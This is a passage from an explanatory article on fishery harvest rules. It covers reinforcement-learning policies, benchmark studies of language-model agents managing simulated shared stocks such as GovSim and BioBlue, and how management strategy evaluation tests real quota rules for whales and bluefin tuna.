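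Whether a discount factor leads to overfishing can depend on how fast the simulated stock grows. Bharadwaj and colleagues used γ = 0.9 per month, which doesn't lead to overfishing in a lake where fish can double every month. The model stock grows far more slowly, so with the same γ, and fishing costs that don't rise as fish become scarce, the optimal policy would be to catch everything at once.

Finally, a policy can be unreliable in conditions it rarely encountered in training. In the 2023 study, the policy for a single species correctly stopped fishing just below its target, but it fished heavily at some very low stock sizes. The researchers think this probably happened because catching the last fish earned extra reward early in training, when a collapse was about to end the episode anyway. Later policies avoided collapse so well that the program seldom returned to those stock sizes to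 correct the error. A good average score can hide this error, which would matter most if a manager applied the policy to an already depleted stock.

Designers can start more training episodes from depleted stocks, or limit what the policy can do. *Asymptotic Analysis of Empirical Dynamic Programming in Infinite-Horizon Stochastic Optimal Control* (2026) describes a harvesting problem in which the program chooses how much stock to leave rather than how much to catch, within a range known to contain the best target. Even an untrained program then can't choose to fish the stock below that range. This protection still depends on an accurate stock estimate. If the lowest permitted target is 300 and a stock of 300 is mistakenly estimated at 500, the program can take 200 and leave only 100.

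## Language-model agents in simulated fisheries

Unlike a program trained by reinforcement learning, a language-model agent usually sets its first catch without practice on the fishery. The best-known tests of such agents use GovSim or a variant of it. The agents in GovSim always share one resource, which makes it hard to tell whether competition or poor management caused a collapse, but the rules are simple enough to rule out several other explanations.

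### The GovSim lake

*Cooperate or Collapse* (Piatti, Jin and colleagues, 2024) simulates a lake that holds at most 100 tonnes of fish and is fished by five copies of a language model. Each month, all five choose a catch privately and at the same time. If they ask for more than the lake holds, the simulator hands out the fish at random, tonne by tonne. A moderator then announces what each agent caught, and the agents discuss it in ordinary language. At the end of the month, the remaining fish double, up to the lake's limit. Fishing ends for good if the stock falls below 5 tonnes, and a run lasts at most 12 months.

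As in the Kant-Q experiments on the same lake, the best plan is for each agent to take 10 tonnes a month, or 120 over the year. If the group empties the lake in the first month, each agent gets only 20 tonnes.

The team also wrote two versions with the same mathematics but different stories, one about shepherds on a shared pasture and the other about factories polluting a river. The table combines five runs of each version.

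| Model | Runs that lasted 12 months | Average months | Average units per agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 53% | 9.3 | 66 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 47% | 6.9 | 59 |
| GPT-4-turbo | 40% | 6.6 | 62 |
| Qwen-110B | 20% | 4.5 | 36 |
| GPT-4 | 7% | 3.9 | 32 |
| Eight other models | 0% | 1.0–1.8 | 20–24 |

These models are now several generations old, so their scores are mainly of historical interest, but the pattern of failure is more useful. Most of the weak models emptied the lake at once, before the agents had communicated, rather than depleting it gradually.

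*Reproducibility Study of "Cooperate or Collapse"* (Curvo, Dragomir and colleagues, 2025) repeated the fishing version with three runs per model. The retested models passed or failed as before. Among the new models, DeepSeek-V3 lasted the full year and caught 119 of the possible 120 tonnes per agent, while GPT-4o-mini emptied the lake in the first month. GPT-4o also lasted the full year but caught only 71 tonnes per agent, so a group can pass the survival test while giving up about 40% of the available catch.

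Sustaining the resource no longer requires a large model. Silverio (2026) found in *Reproducibility Study* that DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, a much smaller model trained to reason before it answers, also succeeded.

### Explaining an early collapse

A manager may deplete a stock because it discounts the future heavily, misjudges the stock's size or knows which month is the last. None of these reasons explains the first-month collapses in GovSim well.

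If the group leaves less than 50 tonnes in the lake, one more tonne left behind becomes two tonnes a month later. Leaving it is therefore better for the group whenever 2γ > 1, where γ is the monthly discount factor. Above 50 tonnes, leaving more adds nothing, because the lake will be full anyway. So leaving exactly 50 tonnes is best at any γ above 0.5. Emptying the lake makes sense only for a group that discounts by more than 100% a month, or about 410,000% a year compounded.

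An individual agent has a stronger incentive to overfish, but ordinary discounting doesn't explain that choice either. Suppose the agent expects the other four to keep taking 10 tonnes each a month. It can take the remaining 60 tonnes now and end the fishery, or take 10 every month. With a monthly discount factor of γ, the steady catch is worth 10/(1 − γ), which exceeds 60 when γ is above 5/6. The agent would prefer the 60 tonnes only if it discounted by more than 20% a month, or about 790% a year.

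The prompt gives the agents the exact size of the stock before each harvest, so they don't have to estimate it. The rules also include a worked example in which 60 remaining tonnes grow back to 100.

The rules also do not specify a final month, and each agent's instruction is to maximise income "in the long run over many months". A group that knew the twelfth month was the last could take 50 tonnes a month for eleven months and then all 100, for a total of 130 tonnes each. But that plan would deplete the lake in December rather than January.

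Two plausible explanations remain. An agent may expect the others to take everything, so that any fish it leaves will only go to them. Or it may fail to work out how much the lake can replace. The GPT-4o-mini results in the reproduction point to the second explanation, because all five agents caught exactly 20 tonnes in every run. That is a fifth of all the fish in the lake, when each agent should have taken a fifth of the 50 tonnes the lake can replace. Agents trying to take as much as possible would have requested more than 100 tonnes in total, and the random allocation would have left them with slightly unequal catches.

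Piatti and colleagues also asked each model to choose a catch outside the group game. Models chose a sustainable amount at most 30% of the time, and their accuracy on this test explained 92% of the variation in how long their groups survived. This correlation is only weak evidence that accuracy caused survival, because stronger models tend to do better on both. But it fits the idea that many groups would have failed whatever their incentives, because their models miscalculated the sustainable catch.

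The fish in the lake also recover unusually quickly from overfishing. If a group leaves 25 tonnes, half the best amount, the fish double to 50, and one month without fishing refills the lake. If the manager of the model stock leaves half the best amount, 250 instead of 500, the stock needs three years without fishing to recover. An agent that succeeds in GovSim may therefore still fail with a slower-growing stock, though an agent that fails in GovSim will probably struggle with a slower stock too.

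### Stated limits and discussion

If the agents can't work out a safe catch, it should help to tell them what it is. Piatti and colleagues added a sentence to each agent's memory to warn it that the stock would shrink if everyone took more than a stated amount. This was based on what philosophers call universalization, which means asking what would happen if everyone did the same. On average, groups then survived four months longer and each agent gained 29 more units. The table shows the effect in the 2025 reproduction.

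| Model | Months survived, standard rules | Months survived, with the added sentence | Tonnes per agent, with the added sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4-turbo | 12 | 12 | 120 |
| GPT-4o | 12 | 12 | 116 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 1 | 12 | 120 |
| GPT-3.5 | 1 | 12 | 89 |
| Llama-3-8B | 2 | 12 | 66 |
| Mistral-7B | 1 | 6.7 | 51 |
| Llama-2-13B | 1 | 1 | 20 |

The sentence contains both a moral question and a number, and the number seems to account for most of its effect. Silverio tested other kinds of social reasoning and found that prompts with explicit numbers consistently outperformed abstract ethical ones. GPT-4o-mini went from the worst possible result to the best once it had a limit to follow. The sentence therefore works like a harvest control rule that someone else has already calculated, and a good score with it is little evidence that an agent could set the limit itself.

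Discussion can also give an agent a limit to follow. When Piatti and colleagues removed discussions for the four models that had survived in more than 10% of runs, overuse of the resource rose by 22%. In most conversations, the agents agreed on a limit at or below the sustainable one. But the first discussion comes after the first harvest, so it can't help a group that has already emptied the lake.

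Curvo and colleagues put different models in the same group to see whether good managers could teach poor ones. In one conversation, a GPT-4o-mini agent that had caught 20 tonnes agreed to take 10 after a DeepSeek-V3 agent explained the problem. All three groups with four DeepSeek agents and one GPT-4o-mini agent lasted the year. Only one of the three groups with three DeepSeek agents and two GPT-4o-mini agents did, and no group with fewer DeepSeek agents did.

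The first harvest explains much of this. If each GPT-4o-mini agent takes 20 tonnes and each DeepSeek agent takes 10, the lake recovers to 80 tonnes with one GPT-4o-mini agent in the group, 60 with two, and 40 with three, so the group has to cut its later catches more with each one added. However, groups of four GPT-4-turbo agents and one GPT-4o-mini agent lasted only 3.7 months on average, although groups made up only of GPT-4-turbo agents manage the lake perfectly. With three runs per group, it's hard to say why.

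Agents in the standard game can object to a large catch but can't punish it. Piatti and colleagues tested how well persuasion alone protects a stock by letting four GPT-4o agents fish for three months, then adding a newcomer. They instructed the newcomer to maximise its own profit and ignore the others' welfare, as a commercial operator might instruct an agent. The share of runs that lasted the year fell from 53% to 33%. In one successful run, the newcomer took a large catch in its first month, then caught less after the others complained.

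The story used to present the problem also affects how well agents manage it. Curvo and colleagues wrote a version with the same mathematics as the lake, in which housemates must remove accumulating rubbish. Most of the models that had failed at fishing, including GPT-4o-mini, kept the house liveable for the full 12 months. The agents sometimes discussed taking turns, which they never did at the lake. An agent that worked out a limit from the growth rule would do equally well in both stories, so these agents were probably relying partly on habits they associate with fishing or housework.

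### Dividing a stock without discussion

Yuan, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Theory of Scene*, removed all communication from GovSim and tested whether agents identical except for a public label (A0 to A4) could still arrive at the same division of the resource. The agents ran on Qwen3.5-35B-A3B and played 50 games of each version.

The researchers compared several ways of instructing an agent to reason. In the simplest, the agent considers the situation and takes the most useful action. In another, it predicts what the others will do and responds to that. In the team's own method, the agent asks whether the agents' work overlaps and whether one agent's use leaves less for the others. If both are true, it divides the resource into shares and takes the one that matches its label. The table shows how much of the 12 months the resource lasted on average.

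| Instruction | Fishery | Pasture | Pollution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take the most useful action | 47% | 21% | 12% |
| Predict the others and respond | 63% | 20% | 14% |
| Work out shares from the situation | 99% | 72% | 85% |

In the fishery, the agents that worked out shares caught a total of 550 of the possible 600 tonnes. Yuan and colleagues explain that predicting what other agents will do can backfire, because an agent that expects others to harvest has a reason to harvest first. A more elaborate prediction method, in which agents test hypotheses about each other's strategies, reached 81% in the fishery but only 23% in the pollution version.

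Agents that divide the resource must also divide the right amount. When the team removed the question about overlapping work, the average across the three versions fell from 85% to 58%. The researchers attribute the drop to agents sharing out the resource's full capacity instead of only the amount it could replace, the same error GPT-4o-mini appears to have made.

The successful method contains a strong hint, since it instructs agents to divide anything that one agent's use leaves less of for the others. Unlike the universalization sentence, it doesn't state a safe catch. The result suggests that a fairly small model can work out a limit when the prompt directs it to the right question.

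### Laws written by the agents

Real fishing communities use binding rules as well as persuasion. *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (Rehm, 2026) adds such rules to GovSim. After each harvest, the five agents can propose laws written as short computer programs. The simulator tests each proposal, the agents vote, and laws that win a majority run automatically in every later round. A law can cap catches, fine an agent, move savings between agents or remove a member.

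In this version, called GovSim-SelfGovern, each of the five agents needs 7 units a round to survive, or 35 in total. Savings can cover a shortfall, but an agent that runs out starves and leaves the game. Rehm tested three fisheries. In the first, the lake can always hold up to 100 units, and the sustainable catch is 50 a round. In the second and third, the lake's capacity falls within a few rounds to 65 and 56 units, which lowers the sustainable catch to 32.5 and 28. Rehm calculates that early abundance can just make up for the later shortfall in the second fishery. In the third, five agents can't live on the harvest alone.

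The eight models were Claude Haiku 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.4 Mini and Nano, Qwen 3.5 Flash and 122B, and Mistral Small 4 and Large 3. Each played five games in every condition. A group counted as surviving intact if it lasted 12 rounds and nobody starved, even if it had voted to remove someone. A round counted as overharvested if the group took more than half the lake's current capacity.

| Final capacity | Intact survival, no laws | Intact survival, with laws | Rounds overharvested, no laws | Rounds overharvested, with laws |
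|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 52.5% | 75% | 21% | 20% |
| 65 | 5% | 5% | 60% | 53% |
| 56 | 0% | 2.5% | 54% | 58% |

The benefit of laws in the abundant fishery is uncertain. In 12 pairs of matched runs, only the group with laws survived intact, and in 3 pairs, only the group without laws did. The p-value is 0.035, or 0.21 after correction for the six comparisons Rehm made. The effect of laws also varied widely between models. With laws, intact survival rose from 0% to 80% for Claude Haiku 4.5 but fell from 60% to 20% for Mistral Small 4.

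On average, the laws hardly changed how often groups overharvested, although 160 of the 226 laws that agents passed in the abundant fishery were catch caps. Intact survival is an imperfect measure of how well a group manages the stock, because agents can also starve by catching too little. Without laws, groups of Mistral Large 3 never overharvested the abundant lake and always lasted 12 rounds, but on average only 1.6 of the five agents survived to the end, and the others starved even though the lake could have fed all five.

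In the abundant fishery, GPT-5.4 Mini groups took 35 units a round, exactly what they needed, and all of them survived. When capacity fell to 56, every run ended in the seventh round after three rounds of overharvesting, with or without laws. A fixed catch of 35 would produce this result. Taking 35 from a lake of 56 leaves 21, which doubles to 42. Taking another 35 leaves 7, which doubles to 14, and the third catch takes the remaining 14.

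Any fixed quota has this weakness, but here the agents couldn't cut the catch late in the game, because each would starve on less than 7. They needed to catch and save some of the lake's surplus in the first rounds. A policy that looked safe in the abundant fishery had left that surplus in the water.

Agents could also restore the balance by removing a member. A lake with a capacity of 56 supplies 28 units a round, enough for exactly four agents. Agents often proposed laws to remove a member, but when the ballot named that member, only 1.6% passed. In a separate test of a single law, 8% of votes approved an immediate removal that named the member, compared with 55% for a removal that would take effect in a later crisis. Groups therefore tended to delay removals that would have reduced pressure on the stock. All seven groups that removed someone in the first three rounds survived intact, compared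 with one of the six that waited until the seventh round or later, though the groups that acted early may have been in better shape to begin with.

Letting the models reason at length before proposing and voting raised intact survival in the harshest fishery from 2.5% to 27.5%, as did giving the group a treasury of 100 units. Longer reasoning cut the share of overharvested rounds from 58% to 35%, and all eleven successful groups reduced their membership. With the treasury, groups still overharvested in 57% of rounds, but ten of the eleven successful groups kept all five members.

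The treasury could cover the shortfall of 7 units a round for 14 rounds, longer than the whole game, but only 11 of 40 groups survived intact. All 11 came from Qwen 3.5 Flash, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Mistral Large 3. The agents had to pass a law before they could use the money, and savings don't help a group that has already emptied the lake. A lack of resources therefore wasn't the only obstacle for most of the models.

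As in the original game, discounting and bad data are unlikely causes of collapse, because the fish still double and the agents know the size of the stock. The description they receive for writing laws includes the current round but not the last one. Unlike in the original game, the lake's capacity changes, so a catch that was safe at the start becomes too large.

### A shared energy store

Even a very impatient group has a reason to conserve a stock that doubles every month. *Draining the Energy Commons* (Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues, 2026) used a resource that grows more slowly, following a logistic curve like the model stock's. Four simulated households share a reserve that holds up to 60 kilowatt-hours (kWh) of electricity and refills fastest when it is half full. After using their own solar power and batteries, they need a total of 11 kWh a night from the reserve, or 2.75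 kWh each. They can also switch off some appliances, or buy from the grid if the reserve runs out.

The agents see the exact state of the reserve and how much it should refill, but they can't talk to each other or see what the others take. The researchers tell each agent to keep its own electricity supply going for as long as the run lasts, but not when the run will end. They also warn the agents that drawing the reserve down heavily can reduce its future capacity. They ran groups of GPT-5.4-mini, Gemini-3.1-flash-lite and Grok-4.3 for 24 rounds, ten times in each condition.

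All three models kept the reserve healthy when it could refill by at least 11 kWh a round and depleted it when it couldn't. At a maximum refill of 10 kWh, each household needed to save only 0.25 kWh a night to keep the reserve stable. At 9.2 kWh, the models emptied the reserve in 29 of 30 runs, on average between rounds 14 and 20 depending on the model. The reserve declined slowly at first and later collapsed, much like the modeled fish stock under a catch of 110.

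Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues checked whether depletion was avoidable by calculating what households that cared only about their own supply would do under different discount factors. Even these households would preserve the reserve at γ = 0.95 per round, but they would drain it at γ = 0.90. The language models' results fell between those for 0.90 and 0.92, and the researchers say that the groups behaved like "impatient optimisers".

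The researchers don't claim that the models actually discount at that rate, and there is good reason to doubt that they do. Each round covers one day and one night, so γ = 0.90 means discounting by 11% a day, whereas the models in *EconEvals* discounted money by about 4% to 11% a year. Poor planning, a partial understanding of how the reserve refills or a failure to coordinate could produce the same decline.

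More reasoning helped only one of the three models, Gemini. At the lowest refill rate, it cut Gemini's average shortfall below the half-full level from 46% to 10%. GPT-5.4-mini and Grok showed no clear change, at 46% and 58%. Since the households couldn't communicate, the experiment didn't test whether a discussion like GovSim's would have prevented the collapse.

### One agent harvesting alone

Pihlakas and Kuriakose (2026), in *BioBlue*, gave one language model a field of potatoes to harvest for 100 steps. The stock follows the rule

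x(t+1) = min(20, (x(t) − h(t) + 1)^1.1)

Here x is the stock and h is the harvest, which must be a whole number. If the agent leaves 15 units, they grow back to the limit of 20, so it can take 5 at every step. Taking 6 at every step slowly depletes the stock. Below the limit, each extra unit left unharvested adds at least 1.1 units to the next step's stock, so an agent whose discount factor γ is above 0.91 per step never gains by overharvesting.

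The model receives the current stock, its full history and two rewards. One equals the harvest, and the other is a penalty for harvests that differ from the running average by more than one unit. According to the prompt, a larger stock regrows more and an empty field never recovers. The second claim is false because the regrowth rule always adds at least one unit, but an agent that believed it would have an extra reason for caution.

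The researchers ran ten trials with each of two models, Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o mini. Claude tended to take too much, which slowed regrowth, while GPT-4o mini tended to let the stock reach its limit and then harvest too little. In one trial, GPT-4o mini settled into repeated harvests of 2, 3 and 4 while the stock stood at 20, so it took an average of 3 when it could have taken 5. The penalty for uneven harvests doesn't justify this, because moving from 3 to 5 would have incurred a penalty of about 0.5 at first and gained 2 at every step.

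Pihlakas and Kuriakose suggest that the model had started copying its own earlier answers, which fits the repeating pattern. They report examples of each failure but no average scores, so it's unclear how much harvest either model usually lost. Both models date from 2024, and newer ones may behave differently.

Five copies of GPT-4o mini emptied the lake in the first month of GovSim, but a single copy was too cautious in BioBlue. Sharing may have caused the difference, since a lone agent has no reason to divide the stock. However, the two tests also use different growth rules and prompts, and BioBlue's prompt includes a direct warning that a larger harvest means less regrowth.

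BioBlue also shows why test length matters. In a related task, the model had to keep two bodily variables, such as a nutrient level, close to their targets. In one trial, GPT-4o mini kept both close to target for about 40 steps, then began to raise one, which ended 227 units above its target of 100. A 12-round game like GovSim would have ended well before the model began to fail.

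## How fisheries test a harvest rule before using it

An agent in GovSim or BioBlue sees exactly how much stock is left, which no real manager knows. Since the 1980s, fisheries scientists have tested harvest rules on simulated stocks where the rule receives the kind of flawed data a manager would get, not the true stock size. The simulated boats can exceed the quota, and the scientists score the rule on what happens to the stock over decades. Scientists call this method management strategy evaluation (MSE). In principle it can test any manager that a computer can run thousands of times, including an AI agent.

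Punt, Butterworth and colleagues (2014), in *Management strategy evaluation*, contrast this method with the traditional approach, in which scientists make their best estimate of the stock and recommend a catch based on it. A management strategy evaluation (MSE) tests the data collection, the estimate and the rule together, because a good rule can fail with bad data, as constant escapement did in Sethi's simulations.

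### The parts of the simulation

The simulation has two parts, one for the fishery and one for its managers. The fishery part starts with operating models, each a complete description of the stock and fleet that could be true. One model might have a growth rate of 0.4, another might have a rate of 0.3, and a third might include a threshold below which the stock dies out. Scientists fit each model to the fishery's past records where possible.

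An observation model then generates survey results and catch reports from the true stock, with realistic errors. An implementation model turns the quota into an actual catch. A diagram by The Pew Charitable Trusts (2019) shows the quota, the real catch and the biased record of that catch as three separate numbers.

The management half, which receives only the simulated data, consists of an estimator and a harvest control rule. The estimator may be a full stock assessment or just an average of recent surveys. The quota set by the rule goes back to the fishery half and changes the stock, which changes the next year's data. Punt and colleagues point out that a forecast that holds the quota constant leaves out this feedback and overstates the risk, because real managers would react to bad news.

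Before running the simulation, decision-makers agree on how to score the harvest rule. "Avoid overfishing" is too vague, so it might become "in any year, the chance of the stock falling below 20% of its unfished size must not exceed 5%". Punt and colleagues recommend reporting at least the average catch, how much the catch varies, and the effect on the stock.

The exact wording of a risk limit matters because a ministry could truthfully quote very different figures for the same rule. Suppose a rule carries a 2% chance each year that the stock will be below the threshold. If the years were independent, the chance of this happening at least once in 30 years would be 45%.

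### One simulated year

Suppose the operating model is the model stock and its true size is 400. The harvest control rule is the one from the earlier example, which sets the quota at 20% of the estimate when the estimate is 500 or more, with the percentage falling steadily to zero at 100. The quota may also change by no more than 10% a year, and last year's was 120.

The observation model draws an error of 20% and produces a survey result of 480. The estimator averages this with a forecast of 520, based on earlier data, and gets 500. The rule would set a quota of 100, but the limit on quota changes keeps it at 108. The boats then land 10% more than their quota and report only the quota.

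| | In the simulated fishery | In the managers' records |
|---|---|---|
| Stock at the start | 400 | 500 |
| Growth | 96 | 100 |
| Catch | 119 | 108 |
| Stock a year later | 377 | 492 |

With a correct estimate and no other errors, the rule would have allowed a catch of 60, and the stock would have grown to 436. The boats took 119, which was 59 too many. The bad estimate accounts for 40 of the excess, the limit on changes for 8, and the boats for 11. Nobody could divide up the excess this way in a real fishery, because the figures in the middle column would be unknown.

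Scientists simulate several decades, then repeat the simulation with new random errors, for every combination of operating model and candidate rule. They usually divide the operating models into a reference set of the most plausible ones and a robustness set of less likely but more troublesome ones. They also run the program with perfect data first, because a rule that fails even then may indicate a bug.

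The results usually show a trade-off. Steadier catches have to be lower on average, because managers will be slow to cut them in bad years. More surveys can allow a higher catch at the same risk, as a 1987 study of South African anchovy found, but the surveys cost money. Scientists have tried to combine such results into a single score, mostly without success, because decision-makers want to see how each rule does on each objective.

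### The whaling rule

One of the first large projects of this kind was for whales. The International Whaling Commission (IWC) paused commercial whaling in the 1980s, partly because scientists could not calculate safe catch limits with the methods they had. According to Hammond and Donovan, the new method took eight years to develop, and the commission adopted it in 1994 as the Revised Management Procedure.

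The core of the whaling rule is a formula that uses only past catches and estimates of abundance from sighting surveys. The formula allows no catch when it estimates that the population is below 54% of its unfished size. Scientists tested it against errors in the catch records and surveys, and against many assumptions about how whale populations grow.

The tests could not determine how cautious the formula should be. The commission chose a setting that left a standard simulated population at 72% of its unfished size after 100 years. Norway, which uses the formula to manage its minke whaling, later chose 60%, which allows larger catches. *Simulation trials for a re-tuned Catch Limit Algorithm* (Aldrin, Huseby and Schweder, 2006) reports trials of a version with a changed setting. Japan also used 60% when it left the whaling convention and resumed commercial whaling in July 2019. The resulting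 limits, according to the Fisheries Agency of Japan, are 187 Bryde's whales, 171 common minke whales and 25 sei whales.

The IWC itself has never used the procedure for commercial whaling, though its reviews help to set quotas for aboriginal hunts. In 2003 it adopted a separate rule for the bowhead whales that people hunt off Alaska and Russia. Several teams competed to design that rule, and the commission chose an average of the best two designs. The commercial procedure is among the most thoroughly simulated harvest rules, but there is little evidence of how it performs in the ocean.

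### Limits on quota changes

Many tested rules limit how much a quota can change at once, because crews and processors need time to adjust. The limit does little harm while the stock is in fair condition, but it can slow recovery after a sharp drop. Suppose the quota is 100, a bad year cuts the model stock from 500 to 300, and the stock estimate is exact. Without a limit, the rule would cut the quota to 30, and the stock would reach 354 a year later. If the quota can fall by only 10% a year, the stock takes five years to reach that size.

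If the bad year leaves only 200, the same limit destroys the stock. The stock grows by 64 in the first year, but the quota can fall only to 90. The quota keeps falling too slowly, so the stock drops below 100 after five years and the boats take the last fish in the ninth. Without the limit, the rule would have allowed a catch of 10 and the stock would have recovered. An MSE can expose this problem before anyone uses the rule, if the trials include a bad enough year. Designers can then remove the limit when the stock is below a certain size.

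### Southern bluefin tuna

The best-documented success is southern bluefin tuna, a large and valuable fish that several countries catch in the southern oceans. From 2002 to 2011, the Commission for the Conservation of Southern Bluefin Tuna (CCSBT) developed and tested a rule called the Bali Procedure, which guided quotas from 2012 to 2020. Over the decade to 2020, the spawning stock rose from about 5% of its original size to about 20%.

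It's hard to say how much of the recovery came from the rule. The member countries had already cut the quota before the rule took effect, and there was no similar stock for comparison that was managed without one. But the countries followed a formula for nine years while the stock was badly depleted, whereas Canada failed to keep to its target for northern cod.

The Bali Procedure depended on an aerial survey of young tuna. When the survey ended, the commission needed a new rule, and in 2019 it adopted the Cape Town Procedure. The new procedure uses three kinds of data (CCSBT, 2025). Gene tagging estimates the number of two-year-old fish by taking DNA from some of them, releasing them, and checking how many turn up in later catches. Close-kin mark-recapture estimates the number of adults from how often samples contain close relatives, which happens more when there are fewer adults. The third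 input is the catch rate of Japanese longline boats. The first two don't assume that catch rates follow abundance, so they offer some protection against the hyperstability seen in northern cod.

Scientists tuned the rule to give a 50% chance that the spawning stock would reach 30% of its original size by 2035. Each quota lasts three years and may differ from the previous one by at most 3,000 tonnes. CCSBT explains that the operating models also include a plausible amount of illegal and unreported fishing, so the rule doesn't depend on every boat obeying it.

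In the 2026 assessment, the stock's reproductive output was at 28% of its original level (range 21% to 37%). CCSBT now expects the stock to reach the 30% target by 2028, seven years early. It set the quota for 2027–2029 at 23,647 tonnes a year, up by the full 3,000 tonnes.

### Exceptional circumstances

A tested rule is known to work only in conditions like those in its trials. Most management procedures therefore include a provision for exceptional circumstances, which lets managers suspend or override the rule when conditions fall outside those tested. Suppose nearly all simulations of the model stock predicted a survey result between 350 and 700 after three years, and the actual survey found 200. Either the stock or the survey is behaving in a way nobody tested, so the rule's good record in simulation is no longer much reason to trust the next quota it sets.

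Scientists check for this every year in southern bluefin tuna. The review by CSIRO (2025), Australia's national science agency, covered the state of the stock, the data used in the rule, changes in how boats fish, and whether catches had exceeded the quota.

CCSBT reports that in 2026 its scientific committee declared exceptional circumstances because the catch rate for 2025 was unexpectedly high. A sudden rise could mean more fish, or only that boats had become better at finding them. The committee cited the upward trend in catch rates, judged the risk to the stock to be low, and left its advice unchanged. The high catch rate had not raised the new quota, which the committee had calculated a year earlier.

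A provision for exceptional circumstances gives managers back some of the discretion that a fixed rule takes away. They can use it to respond to a heatwave that kills most of the stock, but also to avoid an unwelcome cut in the catch. Procedures therefore usually specify in advance what counts as exceptional and who decides.

### Atlantic bluefin tuna since 2022

Atlantic bluefin are harder to manage because an eastern and a western stock mix, so boats on one side of the ocean catch fish from the other. The International Commission for the Conservation of Atlantic Tunas (ICCAT) tested rules for both stocks together. According to ICCAT (2021), the reference set had 48 operating models, one for each combination of three assumptions about the number of young fish, two about maturity and natural deaths, four about the size of the stocks, and two about how much weight to give to data on fish lengths.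 The analysis covered the next 30 years, and independent reviewers checked the code.

ICCAT adopted a harvest rule in 2022 and a protocol for exceptional circumstances in 2023, according to its overview. In 2025 the rule gave a western quota of 2,568 tonnes a year for 2026–2028, but the commission set 3,081.6 tonnes instead (ICCAT, 2025). That was 13% higher than the old quota, which implies that the old quota was about 2,730 tonnes and that the rule had called for a cut of roughly 6%.

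The size of the increase came from the protocol, which treated a catch as exceptional only if it exceeded the rule's quota by more than 20%. The new quota of 3,081.6 is exactly 120% of the rule's 2,568. The tolerance for catches above the quota thus became part of the quota, and any catch above the new quota now counts as an exceptional circumstance.

ICCAT's scientists had been unable to agree on whether exceptional circumstances already existed. Under the commission's rules, the calculated quota applies unless someone confirms that such circumstances exist. The European Union complained that ICCAT had "stretched the scientific advice to the maximum". ICCAT's press release (ICCAT, 2025) nevertheless describes the quotas as "based on the current management procedures". The commission has promised to follow the rule strictly for 2029–2031, but it may revise the rule itself in 2028.

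One higher quota will probably not deplete the stock, but it means the commission is no longer using exactly the rule it tested. An MSE could include this behaviour, for instance with an implementation model in which politicians reject most cuts. A rule that still performed well under those conditions would be a safer choice.

Pacific bluefin, which once fell to 2.6% of its historic size, may soon provide another test. *Pacific bluefin tuna will get some help* (De Augustinis, 2026) reports that in September 2026, after ten years of work, countries in the eastern Pacific adopted a harvest strategy that cuts catches automatically if the stock declines again. The strategy already contains an exception. Negotiators loosened the limit on quota changes for 2027–2028, and Pew urged them not to make such ad hoc changes again, according to records from the WCPFC, which manages tuna farther west.

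### Untested worlds and political choices

A harvest rule can pass every trial and then be used in conditions its designers never simulated. For example, Martien, Gregovich and Punt point out in *Defining the appropriate 'Unit-To-Conserve' under the International Whaling Commission's Revised Management Procedure* that most of the original whaling trials assumed either a single population or two that never exchanged members. None tested a range of dispersal rates, even though whalers could wipe out a local group if few whales arrive from elsewhere to replace those that die.

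Pacific sardine shows how a tested rule can go out of date. From 1998 to 2012, managers on the US West Coast used this formula, in tonnes:

quota = (biomass − 150,000) × fraction × 0.87

The last number is the share of the stock in US waters. The fraction ranged from 5% to 15% depending on the water temperature at a pier in southern California, because sardines had seemed to breed better in warm years. With a biomass of 1 million tonnes, that one measurement could move the quota from 37,000 to 111,000 tonnes. Later work found that temperatures at the pier no longer matched those offshore, which were more strongly linked to breeding, so scientists had to test a revised rule.

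Defenders of MSE reply that traditional advice covers even fewer possibilities, because it usually rests on a single model of the stock. Punt and colleagues recommend a range of operating models broad enough that later discoveries narrow it rather than widen it, though they admit that scientists seldom come close to including every important uncertainty. Regular reviews and exceptional-circumstances provisions are meant to address the uncertainties the models leave out.

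These safeguards work only if the problem shows up in the data. A steady 25% overestimate of the model stock does not show up, because the manager's forecasts match the later estimates almost exactly. Designers therefore have to build lasting bias into the trials from the start. Punt and colleagues suggest checking that the simulated manager's errors are as large as those in past assessments of the real stock.

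An MSE is also limited to comparing rules that someone has thought of, as Montealegre-Mora and colleagues object, so a better rule may go untested. Machine-learned rules can be added to the candidates.

Another objection is that the result depends on political choices. In one Atlantic bluefin scenario, the western stock keeps shrinking even if nobody fishes in the west, because boats in the east catch too many of its fish. Butterworth, Miyagawa and Jacobs, in *Further investigations of simple "fixed proportion" candidate management procedures*, ask whether that scenario is plausible enough to count. The evidence may not settle the question, and the negotiators have an interest in the answer, because eastern countries may have to accept lower quotas to protect the western stock if the scenario counts.

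Punt and colleagues accept that MSE mixes science with policy, but want politicians to choose the objectives and scientists to judge what is plausible. The choices are still political, but they are on record, so anyone can see that Norway chose 60% where the IWC chose 72%. When a minister sets a quota above the scientific advice, as Canada's did in 1989, it is much harder to tell what level of risk the minister had in mind.

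The most serious criticism of MSE is that it creates false confidence. Marie-Joëlle Rochet and Jake Rice asked in the title of a 2009 article whether it was "ignorance disguised as mathematics". To simulate uncertainty, scientists must assume how large the errors are and how often extreme ones occur, and they rarely have the data to know. Doug Butterworth and colleagues replied that many of the supposed flaws were misinterpretations of the method. In the 2014 guidelines, he and his co-authors acknowledged that a badly conducted MSE can be less useful than traditional advice.

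Management strategy evaluation (MSE) is more reliable for comparing harvest rules than for estimating the chance of a collapse. If one rule beats another in nearly all of 48 operating models, that result can still hold even if each model contains a good deal of error. An estimate that a rule has a 3% chance of causing a collapse deserves much less trust, because it depends heavily on how often the designers allowed disasters to happen in the models.

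### Running a rule on past data

Scientists can also run a retrospective test, in which they feed a rule old records one year at a time and note when it would first have given a warning.

Fiorentino (2026) tested a decision tree for fisheries where new gear is spreading, which can happen faster than regulators respond. If there are at least six consecutive years of landings data, a program screens them. Otherwise, experts work through a structured set of questions. On past data from the Mediterranean fishery for silver scabbardfish, the method would have given an early signal and supported precautionary limits. In a swordfish fishery with little data, its advice agreed with precautionary decisions that authorities had already made. Fiorentino also tested the program on simulated sudden and gradual increases in landings, and says the method needs further validation.

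The growing fleet on the model stock shows why a screen for rising landings could help. After six seasons, the yearly catch has risen from 60 to 115 and the stock is still at 774, more than twice its size when catches begin to fall. But the screen would miss a stock that declines under a steady catch, as the model stock does at 110 a year.

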